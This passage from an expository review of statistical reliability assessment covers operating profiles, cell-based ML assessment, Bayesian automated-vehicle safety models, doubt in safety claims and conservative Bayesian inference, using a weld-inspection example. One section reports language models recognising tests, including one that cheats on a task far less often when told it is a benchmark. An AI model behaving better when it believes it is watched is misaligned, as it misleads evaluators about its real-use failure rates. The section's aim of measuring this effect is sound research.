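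An assessor can tolerate an error of a factor of three if she allows for it. Based on the results of Reichherzer and colleagues, she might ask for an estimate below 1 in 3,000 before claiming 1 in 1,000. She would then be roughly 90% sure of the claim, provided that her case resembled their 41. The weld network's scores might allow a similar extrapolation from the flaws it barely caught. But if the archive contains only thin plate, it has no scores from which to extrapolate to the hardest flaws in thick plate.

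## Operating conditions the tests did not represent

An archive with no thick plate is an extreme case. More often, the tests include every kind of weld the plant inspects, but in the wrong proportions. Suppose the system misses 0.1% of the flaws in routine welds and 5% of those in a new alloy, and the alloy accounts for 1% of the flawed welds in the tests but 5% of those in the plant's work. The operating-profile sum, which weights each miss rate by its share of the flawed welds, gives a failure probability of $0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0015$ in the tests and $0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0035$ in use, more than twice as much. A longer test with the same mix would estimate the first figure more precisely but would not bring it closer to the second. A single figure also doesn't show that the alloy accounts for over 70% of the misses in use, or that a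 plant welding only the alloy would face a miss rate of 5%.

If the test record shows what kind each weld was, the assessor can estimate the two miss rates separately and combine them in the proportions of real use. This removes the bias, but the alloy's miss rate remains uncertain because few of the test welds are in the alloy. A test of 3,000 flawed welds with the original mix contains only 30 in the alloy, and a system that misses 5% of them has a 21% chance of catching all 30. If a system does catch all 30, a uniform prior still gives a 95% upper bound of 9% on the alloy's miss rate, and a miss rate at that bound would add 0.0046 to $p$.

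She would get a more precise estimate by changing the mix. With 3,000 tests, the best split includes about 800 alloy welds and cuts the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) from 0.0021 to 0.00075. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The best split depends on the miss rates, so she needs a rough idea of them before she starts.

### Dividing the input space into cells

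The calculation works only because somebody noticed that the alloy mattered. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, rely less on such insight. They divide the inputs themselves into many small cells, each containing inputs that are nearly alike. Their reliability assessment model estimates the probability $\lambda$ that a classifier mislabels a random input from real use:

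$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i.$$

Here $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the share of real inputs that fall in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the fraction of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The sum works the same way as in the alloy example, but with thousands of situations instead of two.

The method has four steps:

1. Choose the size of the cells. They should be smaller than the shortest distance between two data points with different labels, so that each cell has one right answer. In the worked example, where the inputs are points in a square, that distance is 0.004013. The cells are 0.004 wide and form a grid of 250 by 250.
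2. Estimate the operating profile. Kernel density estimation places a small bump of probability on each data point and adds the bumps up, which gives every cell a share of the inputs.
3. Measure how the classifier behaves in each cell, by drawing random inputs from it and counting the errors. This is evidence of robustness, meaning that small changes to an input leave the answer correct.
4. Combine the estimates and their variances.

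The variance of the result is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda) = \sum_i \left( E[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Op}_i) + E[\mathrm{Op}_i]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\lambda_i) + \mathrm{Var}(\lambda_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Op}_i) \right),$$

so ignorance of the profile counts as well as ignorance of the classifier. It can matter a great deal. If the weld assessor knows the alloy's miss rate is 5% but knows its share of the work only to within about two percentage points, the doubt about the share alone gives $p$ a standard deviation of about 0.001, as large as her limit.

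Step 3 needs the right answer for every cell. Labelled data supply it for some cells, and if the labels in a cell conflict, Dong and colleagues cautiously count the whole cell as a failure. But most cells contain no data, and for these they treat the classifier's own majority answer as correct. If the classifier is consistently wrong throughout such a cell, the method records the cell as perfectly reliable. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where a classifier has regions of very bad performance, and suggest paying people to label inputs there.

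They tried the method on three artificial datasets of points in a square:

| Dataset | Error on the test set | Average over cells, all weighted equally | Average weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the worked example, both the errors and the inputs cluster near the boundary between the two classes, so weighting by the profile raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%. The gap between the first and last columns is harder to accept. The method assumes that the data are a fair sample from real use, so the ordinary test error should estimate the same quantity. Yet the two differ by a factor of almost ten with sparse data and 1.5 with dense data. Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the classifiers are robust. The smoothing of the profile might also explain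 part of it, as might the vote in empty cells, which are more common when data are sparse.

The stated uncertainty doesn't cover this kind of error. In the worked example, the 97.5% upper bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The bound is so close to the estimate because the method treats the estimation errors in 62,500 cells as independent, so they largely cancel out. Dong and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify and say they assume it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable.

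Images are much harder than points in a square, because every pixel adds a dimension. Even with only two levels of brightness per pixel, a 28-by-28 picture of a handwritten digit would require about $10^{236}$ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress each picture into 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the profile in that smaller space. They then test the classifier on a random selection of small regions around pictures they already have. They assume that this selection is the main source of uncertainty, and ignore the errors in the profile and in each region's failure rate.

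With this version they assessed classifiers of digits and small photographs, a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises objects such as pipes and gas tanks, and a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, lowered the estimated failure probability in the first three cases. On the wheeled robot it cut the detector's average precision on ordinary images from 0.98 to about 0.81, which a test of robustness alone would have missed. They warn that such a large loss can make a system less reliable overall.

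They call these solutions practical compromises and list what remains difficult:

- learning a profile in many dimensions from sparse data
- finding the right answer for unlabelled inputs
- knowing how inputs vary within a small region
- measuring failures that are rare there
- choosing regions fairly on a limited budget.

They also note that developers usually collect balanced data, with plenty of every category, so the data do not follow the profile. The image version also samples only around existing images, which matters to the weld plant because an alloy missing from the archive gets no weight.

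### Why accident-free driving can raise the estimated risk

Dividing use into coarser situations avoids the problem of dimensions. Other assessment methods, such as CUBICS and HIP-LLM, also divide use into situations or domains. Developers of automated vehicles specify an operational design domain, a list of the road types, weather and other conditions in which they claim the vehicle is safe. Popov (2025) used such conditions in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* to criticise models like Kalra and Paddock's, which have a single accident rate for all miles.

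Popov's multivariate model represents uncertainty about both the accident rate in each driving condition and the share of miles driven in each. Each accident rate has its own beta distribution. The shares have a joint Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to several shares that add up to 1. Each mile driven adds evidence about the accident rate in its condition and increases that condition's expected share of future miles.

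In an invented example, an assessor initially expects 10% of the driving to be in the most dangerous of five conditions. Five cars then drive a total of 500 miles, 127 of them in that condition, without an accident.

| Condition | Share of miles, before | Share of miles, after | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before | Accidents per 1,000 miles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22.8% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
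| 2 | 10% | 22.2% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 24.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 17.7% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 12.5% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| All | | | 2.3 | 2.5 |

The estimated rate falls in every condition, as it should after driving without accidents, but the overall rate rises because the cars spent far more time in dangerous conditions than the assessor had expected. If they had divided their time between conditions as expected, the overall rate would have dropped to just under 2.0.

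Before the drive, the assessor was 41% confident that the overall rate was at most 2 in 1,000. A single-rate model with the same prior raises this to 56%, while the multivariate model lowers it to 36%. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favourable prior consistent with her stated beliefs, but its result, 54%, is still higher than the multivariate model's because it applies that prior only to a single rate.

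Popov points out that the single-rate model implicitly assumes a mile in one condition is equally good evidence about all the others, so a sunny mile on a motorway counts the same as a snowy mile in a city. The multivariate model assumes the opposite, that a mile in one condition is no evidence about any other. Popov accepts that this may be hard to justify too, since one fault can cause accidents in several conditions. The truth is probably somewhere in between. The proposed remedy is to model how the rates depend on one another, but nobody yet has a credible way to obtain the numbers this would need.

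The rise from 2.3 to 2.5 also depends on treating the 500 miles as a sample of future driving. If the company chose the routes for testing, they are weak evidence of where customers will drive. The assessor should then leave the shares unchanged, and her estimate falls to just under 2.0. Popov's criticism still holds, because a single-rate model gives the same answer in both cases. Such a model is adequate when the profile is stable and the tests match it, which Popov thinks may be true of a large fleet but is unlikely early in deployment.

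Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, uses the same separation to share data across a fleet. Each car reports its miles and accidents in each condition, and the manufacturer sends back the pooled evidence on accident rates. The car combines these rates with a profile learned from its own driving, since the fleet's average profile may not describe any actual car. In the paper's invented fleet, a car that drove mainly in the two safest conditions would estimate its rate at 1.9 accidents per 1,000 miles, compared with 2.1 from its own records alone. A car that drove nearly half its miles in the most dangerous condition would estimate 2.6, compared with 3.0 from its own records.

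A manufacturer could then warn or recall only the cars at high risk instead of the whole fleet. So far the only evidence is invented examples, because the accident databases Popov examined from the US, the UK and Germany lacked the necessary detail about conditions. Nuclear plants could pool their weld inspection results in the same way, even though each has its own mix of welds. They would have to run the same version of the network on similar imaging equipment, or the miss rate for a given kind of weld would differ from plant to plant.

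### When the inputs change

A change in imaging equipment can cause distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. The alloy example is a mild case because only the proportions changed, so reweighting the test results corrects the estimate. If a new scanner makes the radiographs grainier, the miss rates themselves may change, so the assessor needs new tests.

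Users change their behaviour too. When OpenAI forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour from people's conversations with an earlier model, it cautioned that the mix of real traffic drifts over time. Dong and colleagues propose re-estimating the profile during operation, with a detector for sudden changes. Such monitoring avoids the work of labelling, but without labels it can show only that the plant is inspecting more alloy, not whether the system is missing more flaws.

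The hardest case is an input of a kind that nobody foresaw. If such inputs make up a share $u$ of demands and the system fails on a fraction $m_{\text{new}}$ of them, then

$$p = (1-u)\,p_{\text{known}} + u\,m_{\text{new}}.$$

An assessor can bound or estimate $u$ if future welds come from the same source as past ones. If inspectors examine 3,000 flawed welds and find that each belongs to a known kind, she can be 95% confident, by the calculation she used for a test without misses, that fewer than 1 flawed weld in 1,000 is of a new kind. If some kinds turned up only once, she can use the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical formula, which puts the chance that the next weld is of a new kind at the share of welds that were the only one of their kind. Six such welds among 3,000 would give 0.2%. Neither calculation accounts for a change in the source, such as a manager's decision to buy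 a different alloy.

The archive contains no evidence about $m_{\text{new}}$. In de Finetti's approach, an assessor can still state a probability, because she can still choose between bets. But one assessor might say 0.01 and another 0.9, and no number of further tests on familiar welds would resolve the disagreement, so such a figure is of little use to a regulator. It is safer to assume that the system fails on every unforeseen input, and then a value of $u$ of just 1 in 1,000 uses up the plant's whole allowance for misses.

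The alternative is to restrict use to conditions that the tests covered. Suppose the plant sends alloy welds to human inspectors, but a filter wrongly lets 2% of them through to the network. The network's misses drop to $0.00095 + 0.05 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001$ of all flawed welds, which just meets the limit but excludes the inspectors' own misses on the alloy. Similarly, an automated vehicle that detects that it is outside its design domain should stop safely. Popov notes that both the detection and the stop can fail, but leaves the consequences out of the model. The plant could calculate its filter's contribution only because it knew about the alloy, and nobody can measure how often a filter lets through a kind of weld that nobody has seen.

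### Tests that a model can recognise

A test can contain the right tasks in the right proportions and still fail to represent use if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. The weld network gives the same answer to the same radiograph whether or not it is being tested, but some language models show signs of recognising evaluations. In the operating-profile sum, "recognisably a test" is then a situation with its own failure probability, and it may cover most of the tests and almost none of the use. Researchers who study human crews also worry about whether behaviour in a simulator predicts behaviour in a real event.

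In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result held more widely, tests that Fable 5.2 could easily recognise would understate its rate of cheating by a factor of about five, and running the same tests for longer would not correct the error.

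OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already warned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Signs that a model recognises a test do not show how far its test results are off. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema says Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. An assessor would need both to correct a failure rate measured in tests. She could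 get a rough idea by running the same tasks with and without cues that they are tests, as peralice did, and a better one by comparing the test results with failures counted in real use.

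## Doubt about a safety claim and conservative Bayesian inference

Every failure probability estimated from tests depends on an argument as well as on the test results. The weld assessor's argument relies on assumptions about the archive, its labels and later retraining, any of which could be false without her knowing. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) argue in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that every claim of high safety carries some doubt of this kind, however carefully engineers check it. They want the failure probability to include a separate term for this doubt.

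Suppose a manufacturer claims that a new type of aircraft has at most a 1 in a million chance of a mishap on each flight, and an assessor is 90% confident that the supporting argument is correct. If the argument is wrong she knows nothing about the aircraft, so the chance could be as high as 1. All she can say about the first flight is that the probability of a mishap is at most

$$0.9 \times 10^{-6} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.1.$$

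Bishop and colleagues used this example when they presented their paper. The bound is 100,000 times the advertised figure, and almost all of it comes from the doubt. In general, if the claim is that the failure probability is at most $y$, the doubt about the claim is $d$, and the system can be no worse than $z$ even if the claim is wrong, then

$$P(\text{next demand fails}) \le (1-d)\,y + d\,z.$$

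If an assessor is 99% confident that a system's probability of failure is no worse than 1 in a billion, and certain that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000, the resulting bound is still only about 1 in 100,000.

The calculation has three premises. The first, which few people would deny, is that an approved claim may be wrong. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, reach the same view from philosophy, treating the conclusions of safety arguments as fallible knowledge. The second, which is more controversial, is that a probability can represent the doubt. The third is the value of $z$. Setting it to 1 is extreme, since a weld network would be unlikely to miss every flaw even if its safety argument were wrong. Bishop and colleagues remark that wrong claims usually seem not to be very dangerously wrong. So 0.1 is an upper bound for someone with no other knowledge, not an estimate of how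 often new aircraft crash.

### Wrong claims and what they mean for licensing

Their main examples of wrong claims are the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that passed certification and then had two crashes within five months, and the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. They also point to airworthiness directives, the orders by which aviation authorities require repairs to aircraft types they have already approved. These cases prove that a thorough approval process can accept a false claim, but they don't show how often it does. A directive records a dangerous flaw, but doesn't establish that the failure probability was above the limit. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025), a set of workshop slides, lists an analysis of the directives as a future report. Until someone has done that analysis, a doubt of 10% is only an illustrative figure.

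Even without a firm figure, the formula matters for licensing because it shows that a modest fall-back claim reduces early risk far more than a stricter main claim. If the aircraft manufacturer could prove 1 in a billion instead of 1 in a million, with the same 10% doubt, the bound would still be 0.1. With the original claim, if the assessor is sure that the aircraft is no worse than 1 in 1,000 even when the main argument fails, the bound drops to about 1 in 10,000. Strigini observes that regulators like to see such material in a safety case (the structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough). It would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but this reasoning justifies including it when there is doubt.

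Safe operation also lowers the bound, quickly at first. After ten flights without a mishap, the aircraft's bound falls from 0.1 to about 0.004. This supports the common practice of introducing a new system in small numbers. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* describes how this reasoning would work for aircraft. Flight tests need only justify the first six months of operation, when few planes are flying. Safe operation in those months then justifies the next six, with more planes, and the authorities can ground the fleet if something goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, present their argument as a more solid basis for how authorities already authorise early operation. In their 2024 talk, the three researchers had expressed surprise that gradual deployment is not part of formal certification.

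The weld network would gain less from this approach, because missed flaws are harder to notice than crashes. A year without a reported miss is evidence only if someone re-inspects the welds that the network cleared. A plant that wanted to build confidence gradually would have to pay for a second inspection during the early period, and the record would be only as reliable as that inspection.

### Where a figure for doubt could come from

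British regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s, when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system stood behind the software, and the regulators accepted the weaker figure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) complain in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that nobody said how confident the assessors were in either number, or needed to be. Extensive testing later supported the 1 in 1,000 figure at a high confidence level. Members of an official study group then discussed a rule that operators be "as confident as reasonably practicable", to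 match the British principle that risks be as low as reasonably practicable, but no one had adopted it by 2011.

The best source for a figure would be a record of how many similar claims, made by similar methods, turned out to be true. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt about the next case, as Littlewood and Strigini showed for development methods. The record is also ambiguous, since a product that has run for years without trouble may still contain a fault. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed an experiment to test whether following a standard justifies confidence that software has no faults.

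Without such records, assessors ask experts. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can supply a full distribution for a failure probability. They point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products in a career and rarely finds out how reliable the good ones were.

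Another approach breaks the argument into parts and combines the confidence in each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a fragment of an argument that an advanced AI model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. The fragment has seven components, all of which must hold. The paper uses two rules. One multiplies the probabilities of the components, which assumes independence. The other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. By either rule, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% in every component. With 95% in each component, confidence in the conclusion is only 70% by the first rule and 65% by the second. A full safety case has many more than seven components, and Barrett and colleagues note that the sum of the doubts can exceed 1, at which point the second rule gives no assurance at all.

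They also tried to make the individual probabilities reproducible by using language models in place of experts in a variant of the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise. This addresses the complaint that a developer's own figures are subjective and opaque, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong. The models would need a record of such judgements checked against outcomes, which the human experts lack.

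These difficulties make a fair case against putting numbers on confidence in an argument. The inputs are guesses that nobody can check, the answer depends on the rule for combining them, and the result looks more exact than it is. Some researchers prefer a coarser scale. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025, most of them at the assurance company DNV) uses three values to carry the strength of the knowledge behind each claim up through the argument. In such logics the third value usually marks a statement as neither established nor refuted. An assessor then doesn't have to claim to know whether a claim deserves 93% or 97%, but she also gets no number to put into the formula for the next demand.

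Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues applied, gives probability a smaller role. Its developers, Bloomfield and Rushby, first want the argument to be logically sound. Critics then search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and the team removes them or justifies leaving them in. A probability may be attached to the conclusion from outside the argument, but Bloomfield and Rushby advise making a probability for the system itself part of the claim. The weld assessor does this when she argues for "no more than 1 in 1,000". Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers very hard to get, but they still recommend looking for them because the search improves the safety case. They also suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might avoid the loss of confidence that comes from needing all seven components to hold.

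A regulator who licenses a system on the claimed failure probability alone has in effect set the doubt $d$ to zero, even though the doubt remains. The critics are right that a single value of $d$ deserves little trust, so trying several values and seeing whether the decision changes is more informative.

### Finding the least favourable prior

Some of the reasoning at Sizewell seemed to be that being fairly confident of 1 in 10,000 made it safe to claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that as true. In 2011, Bishop and colleagues tried to work out when this step is valid, and their answer became conservative Bayesian inference.

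Conservative Bayesian inference replaces the complete prior of an ordinary Bayesian calculation with only the beliefs that an assessor can defend, perhaps a single statement such as "I am 90% sure that $p$ is no more than 0.0005". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. The method reports the worst answer that can be obtained by updating any of them on the test results. If the assessor's full beliefs are consistent with her statement, the answer they would lead to cannot be worse than the one reported.

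Before any tests the worst prior is easy to find. Her belief $1-d$ that $p$ is at most $y$ does most harm if all of it sits exactly at $y$, and her doubt $d$ does most harm if all of it sits at 1. The average is then

$$(1-d)\,y + d = y + d - yd,$$

which is the earlier formula with $z = 1$. Doubt and claim play symmetrical roles, so the bound can never be smaller than the doubt. To treat 1 in 1,000 as certain on this basis, the Sizewell experts would have needed 99.91% confidence in 1 in 10,000. The weld assessor who is "95% sure" of 1 in 1,000, and can defend nothing more, has to allow a 5.1% chance that the system will miss the next flawed weld.

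After $n$ demands without a failure the doubt can no longer sit at 1, because a system that always fails would have failed. It moves to some lower value $z$, and the probability of failure on the next demand becomes

$$\frac{(1-d)\,y(1-y)^n + d\,z(1-z)^n}{(1-d)(1-y)^n + d\,(1-z)^n}.$$

The worst $z$ is the one that maximizes this expression. Bishop and colleagues prove that no prior consistent with the statement gives a higher probability than this two-point prior.

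The calculation is simplest when the claim is that the system never fails ($y = 0$). Suppose the assessor has 10% doubt about this claim, and the system then handles 1,000 demands without a failure.

| Failure probability if the claim is wrong ($z$) | Chance of passing 1,000 demands | Remaining doubt | Probability that the next demand fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.0005% | 0.00000005 |
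| 0.001 | 0.37 | 3.9% | 0.000039 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 9.1% | 0.000009 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | 9.9% | 0.000001 |

A very bad system would almost certainly have failed during the test, and a nearly perfect one does little harm. The worst case lies between these, at a failure probability close to 1 in 1,000, where the system had a fair chance of passing the test but is still bad enough to matter. This gives a bound of about 0.00004, down from 0.1 before the test. The bound is roughly proportional to the doubt. It would be about 0.000004 with 1% doubt and about 0.00008 with 20%, so an assessor who cannot choose between 1% and 20% is left with bounds that differ by a factor of more than 20.

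A neural network will almost never be perfect, so the weld assessor needs the version in which $y$ is above zero. If she starts with 90% confidence that the network misses at most 1 flaw in 2,000, then after 100 flawed welds without a miss, her upper bound on the probability that it misses the next flaw is 0.00089, which is within the plant's limit. She needed 3,000 welds earlier because she wanted 95% confidence in a limit and relied on the test alone. This test is much shorter because she is bounding the probability of a miss on the next flawed weld, and because she starts with strong confidence from outside the test. She must be able to defend that initial confidence.

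A prior that looks pessimistic before testing can give optimistic predictions afterwards. Strigini and Povyakalo consider an assessor who has 10% doubt that a system is perfect and spreads that doubt evenly over all failure probabilities from 0 to 1. Under this prior, a faulty system would fail half the time on average, but most of the doubt falls on values that a short test can rule out. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the assessor's probability of a failure on the next demand is about 0.0000001, some 350 times lower than the conservative bound. For the same reason, a prior that is worst for one question may be optimistic for another, so the assessor has to find the least favourable prior again whenever the question or the evidence changes.

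### What the method gives for automated vehicles

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's test of whether automated cars are as safe as human drivers, again at 95% confidence. They assumed an engineering goal $\varepsilon$ a hundred times safer than human drivers, and a prior confidence $\theta$ that the developers had met it. With $b$ as the human death rate per mile, the lowest confidence that the assessor could have after $n$ miles without a death is

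$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

With 90% prior confidence that the cars meet the engineering goal, 69 million miles are enough, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, 476 million miles are needed. The conservative method therefore sometimes requires fewer miles than the classical one, because it uses prior knowledge that the classical calculation leaves out. However far the cars drive, it never supports a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below that goal.

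The same formula applies to welds. If the goal is 1 miss in 10,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000, an assessor with 90% prior confidence that the goal is met needs about 830 flawed welds without a miss. An assessor with 10% prior confidence needs about 5,700. The method requires fewer welds than the classical test only if the assessor's prior confidence is above about 56%.

Zhao and colleagues base such confidence mostly on components that are not learned. Their cars have simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the vehicle, which engineers can verify by conventional means. There is no obvious reason to have 90% confidence in a weld network that lacks an equivalent backup.

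They also extended the method to updates. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving. If she is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles needed for a version assessed from scratch because that assessment began with 90% confidence in the version's engineering goal, whereas here the assessor has said only that the new version is probably no worse than the old. An assessor who has direct evidence about the new version should state it, because the method otherwise uses the most pessimistic assumptions that her stated beliefs allow.

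### Correlated tests

All these calculations assume that the result of each demand is independent of the others. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) also allows the assessor to doubt this assumption. Its model has two unknowns, the failure probability and the probability that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, the first result determines all the others. A system with a 1% failure probability then has a 99% chance of passing a test of any length, so a longer test provides no further evidence.

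Three hypothetical assessors of a nuclear protection system are initially between 60% and 83% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and they assign a 5% probability to the tests being positively correlated. As the system passes more tests, their conservative confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. If they had assumed that the tests were independent, it would have risen towards certainty.

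A simplified weld example shows why. The assessor considers three possibilities:

- The tests are independent and the network misses 1 flaw in 10,000 (75%).
- The tests are independent and it misses 1 in 1,000, or slightly more (20%).
- The test images are near-copies of one another, so that a network which catches the first flaw catches them all, although its miss rate in use is over the limit (5%).

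As the network keeps passing, the second possibility becomes less likely, and her confidence that the network meets the limit rises from 75% to about 90% at around 3,500 flawed welds. After that, the first possibility loses probability to the third, because even a network that misses 1 flaw in 10,000 should eventually miss one, while under the third the record would stay clean forever. By 30,000 flawed welds, her confidence has fallen to 43%.

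A record that looks too good should make an assessor suspicious of the test. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may be too easy to be representative, or that failures may go undetected. Suspecting negative correlation, in which failures and successes tend to alternate, makes practically no difference when there are no failures.

In a longer paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that the collapse does not happen if the system might be perfect. A perfect system explains an endless clean record as well as a rigged test does, so confidence levels off. In the weld example, it would level off at about 94% if the good network never missed. The possibility of perfection is little help with a neural network. A few failures may help more, because a failure followed by a success shows that one result does not decide all the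 rest. In the automated-vehicle example, failures allow confidence to eventually approach certainty, which it cannot do with an endless clean record.

The collapse depends on the most extreme kind of correlation and on tests much longer than the weld plant could afford. At 3,000 flawed welds, the simplified example is still close to its peak. But the suspicion limits that peak to 90%, below the 95% that the assessor wants, and more of the same images will not raise it to 95%. Taking flaws from several plants and film types would help her more, because it would reduce the 5%.

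### When the justified confidence is zero

Learned systems do fail in tests, and failures strongly affect the method's result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the lowest probability that a system will handle its next $m$ demands, after any mixture of successes and failures. If the assessor has stated only one belief, such as "90% sure that $p$ is at most 1 in 10,000", and the system has failed even once, this lowest probability is zero, even if the system has also succeeded a million times.

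The result is zero because her 90% covers every failure probability from 0 to 1 in 10,000, and the least favourable prior puts all of it at 0. A system with a failure probability of 0 cannot fail, so the observed failure rules out that value and leaves none of the 90%. The remaining 10% can then lie as close to 1 as the worst case requires. To avoid this, she must be able to justify placing some of her belief between 0 and 1 in 10,000, on a system that is very reliable but not perfect.

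Salako and Muhammad expect readers to find the result too conservative, and consider that reaction misguided because, in their view, the zero shows how little the assessor has said. They are right that her single statement does not exclude the unfavourable reading. But most people who say "at most 1 in 10,000" of a neural network do not mean "probably perfect", and a practical procedure should have them state this before any calculation.

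The results of Zhao and colleagues depend on such an extra statement, namely that no car can have a death rate below 1 in $10^{15}$ miles, because tyres burst and engines fail. This floor has no effect if there are no deaths, but after one death it is the only thing that keeps the answer above zero. With one death, they require 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. Changing the floor to 1 in $10^{12}$ would reduce their requirement to about 2.2 billion miles under the same formula, although nobody could measure either floor.

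Salako and Muhammad also compare their method with a uniform prior. To be 99% sure that a system will handle its next 46 demands, an assessor with the uniform prior needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. If she states only how much of that prior falls in each of three ranges, the conservative method requires 46,861. If one failure occurs, the figures are 9,229 and 52,320. The difference shows how much the uniform-prior result depends on the detailed shape of the prior, which few assessors could defend. As she states her beliefs over finer ranges, the two results converge.

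### Is the method too cautious to use?

One objection is that nobody holds the least favourable prior. No engineer thinks that a network's miss rate must be either exactly 1 in 2,000 or exactly one other number. The values the prior favours also change as testing continues, so a series of conservative bounds doesn't describe how any one person would learn. Salako and Muhammad reply that the constraints represent the assessor's beliefs, and the two-point prior is only a device for finding the worst answer they allow. This is a good reply as far as validity goes, since a bound can be correct even if nobody holds the prior that attains it.

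Bishop and colleagues concede in their 2011 paper that the method can be more pessimistic than any real expert, which makes the bound less useful. Someone who is 90% sure that $p$ is at most $y$ would normally give some credence to values well below $y$, and would come to believe them after a very long record without failures. The method never gives a bound below $y$, however long the record. They suggest that the expert could also state her confidence in a smaller bound, or give some probability that the system is perfect, and they think real experts would find the second easier to justify. For a learned system, however, only the first remedy is realistic, and it requires a judgement about very small probabilities, which they say experts are very poor at making.

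The other objection is that the answers are too cautious to guide a decision. The 2011 paper accepts that the bound is too conservative to be of practical use before any testing, but argues that it improves quickly, as the fall from 0.1 to 0.00004 shows. Strigini and Povyakalo call pessimism "a two-edged sword", because it prevents dangerous errors but may leave a prediction useless. They suggest that a regulator could compare the worst case with a developer's more optimistic figure to see how much that figure depends on the choice of prior. In reply to the complaint that a single failure destroys all confidence, they point out that engineers already react this way. When a system with a reputation for perfection fails, engineers take it out of service and look for the fault.

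That habit suits a reactor protection system better than a weld network, which everyone expects to miss some defects. Caution is also less useful for comparing options than for accepting or rejecting one. A plant that judged the network by its worst case and its human inspectors by their average would favour the inspectors even if the network were better. The basic method also has the weakness that Popov found in models with a single accident rate.

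For a learned system, though, the main difficulty is the prior confidence that the method takes as input. Salako and Muhammad suggest that future versions might accept a range instead of an exact figure. If the weld assessor can say only that her confidence in the 1 in 10,000 goal is between 20% and 60%, a cautious regulator would use the 20% and ask for about 4,800 flawed welds without a miss, rather than the roughly 2,800 needed at 60%.

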